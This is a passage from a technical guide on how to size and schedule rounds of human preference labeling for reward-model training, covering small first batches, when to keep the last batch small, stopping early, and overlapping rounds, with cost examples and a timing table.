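A small first batch limits the cost of early mistakes. In the three-round plan, equal batches contain about 22,200 labels each. If unclear instructions force the team to discard 30% of the first batch, it loses about $33,000, compared with $7,500 for a first batch of 5,000 labels. The first batch also tends to go stale soonest because its responses come from the weakest policy. Llama 2's weekly batches grew over time, as do the batches in most theoretical schedules for minimizing regret.

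The first batch can also help the team choose the later ones. Liu and colleagues at Skywork began with a small, carefully checked set of comparisons. They then selected more that resembled the ones their reward model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence.

Early rounds can also show how large the remaining batches should be. Qiu and colleagues start by having people label a test set and another 1% of the images. After each batch, their method updates its predictions of accuracy and cost. Once the predicted total cost changes by less than 5% from one batch to the next, usually after about three batches, the method switches to larger ones. It chooses the fewest remaining rounds that keep the total cost close to the predicted minimum. Larger batches did little harm in one of their tests, where changing the batch size typically altered the classifier's error rate by less than 1%. *Fast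 Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (2022) shows theoretically that batches can grow with the pool of unlabeled examples without slowing the best achievable rate of learning.

Starting small is less useful when the team has already tested its instructions on the same labelers. It can also be a bad deal if the vendor charges the same setup fee for 5,000 labels as for 20,000.

### When to keep the last batch small

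A small last batch makes sense if the team might be able to stop early. Suppose each round has a fixed cost of $50,000, and the team may need up to 20,000 more labels but thinks there is an even chance that 10,000 will be enough. At $5 a label, buying all 20,000 in one round costs $150,000. Buying 10,000 first costs $100,000, and half the time the team has to spend another $100,000, so the average is also $150,000. At $10 a label, one round costs $250,000 and the split averages $225,000. With an even chance of stopping early, the split saves money when the labels the team might not need cost more than the fixed cost of an extra round.

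The team also has to recognize when it can stop collecting feedback. *Impact of Batch Size on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2018) found that automatic stopping rules worked worse with larger batches, and that slower learning explained only part of the decline. Basing the decision on fewer past rounds reduced the problem. Preference training is noisier than text classification, so a team would probably need a fixed set of human comparisons to tell whether its latest round made a difference.

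If a team will spend its whole budget regardless, it can't save money by stopping early, so a large last batch is reasonable. By then the team has had the most time to fix its instructions, and the responses come from its best policy. But any mistake in that batch will be harder to correct.

### Overlapping rounds

Rounds can overlap, with labelers working on the next batch while the team checks the last one and updates its models. This saves time, but the team has to choose each batch without the answers to the one before it. The responses being labeled also come from an older policy than they would if labeling paused during training.

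Suppose a team buys 80,000 labels, receives 10,000 a week, and spends two weeks per round on checking and training. The last column shows how many earlier answers the team lacks, on average, when it chooses a comparison.

| Schedule | Total time | Earlier answers missing |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 80,000 | 10 weeks | 40,000 |
| Two separate rounds of 40,000 | 12 weeks | 20,000 |
| Four separate rounds of 20,000 | 16 weeks | 10,000 |
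| Four overlapping rounds of 20,000 | 10 weeks | 25,000 |

The overlapping schedule takes no longer than a single round and gives the team much more information when it chooses comparisons. It is a good choice when the deadline leaves no room for pauses. With two more weeks, though, the team could run two separate rounds, which would leave fewer answers missing and require two refits instead of four.

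The harm from an extra round of lag can vary. In Meta's tests of its chat-character reward models, the extra round made no difference to accuracy on the November batch but lowered it by six points on the December one.

While it trains, a team can reduce the harm by sending labelers comparisons that don't depend on the latest answers, such as random test comparisons and repeats from earlier batches. It can then send the comparisons selected using the new reward model as soon as that model is ready.

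With weekly deliveries, some overlap is hard to avoid. If checking and training take two weeks, the first week's answers can't influence which comparisons are chosen until week four. In a six-week contract, the first three deliveries therefore compare responses from the starting models, and the fourth comes too late to affect the sixth. All six deliveries would count as full rounds only if the team could check the answers and refit its models over a weekend.
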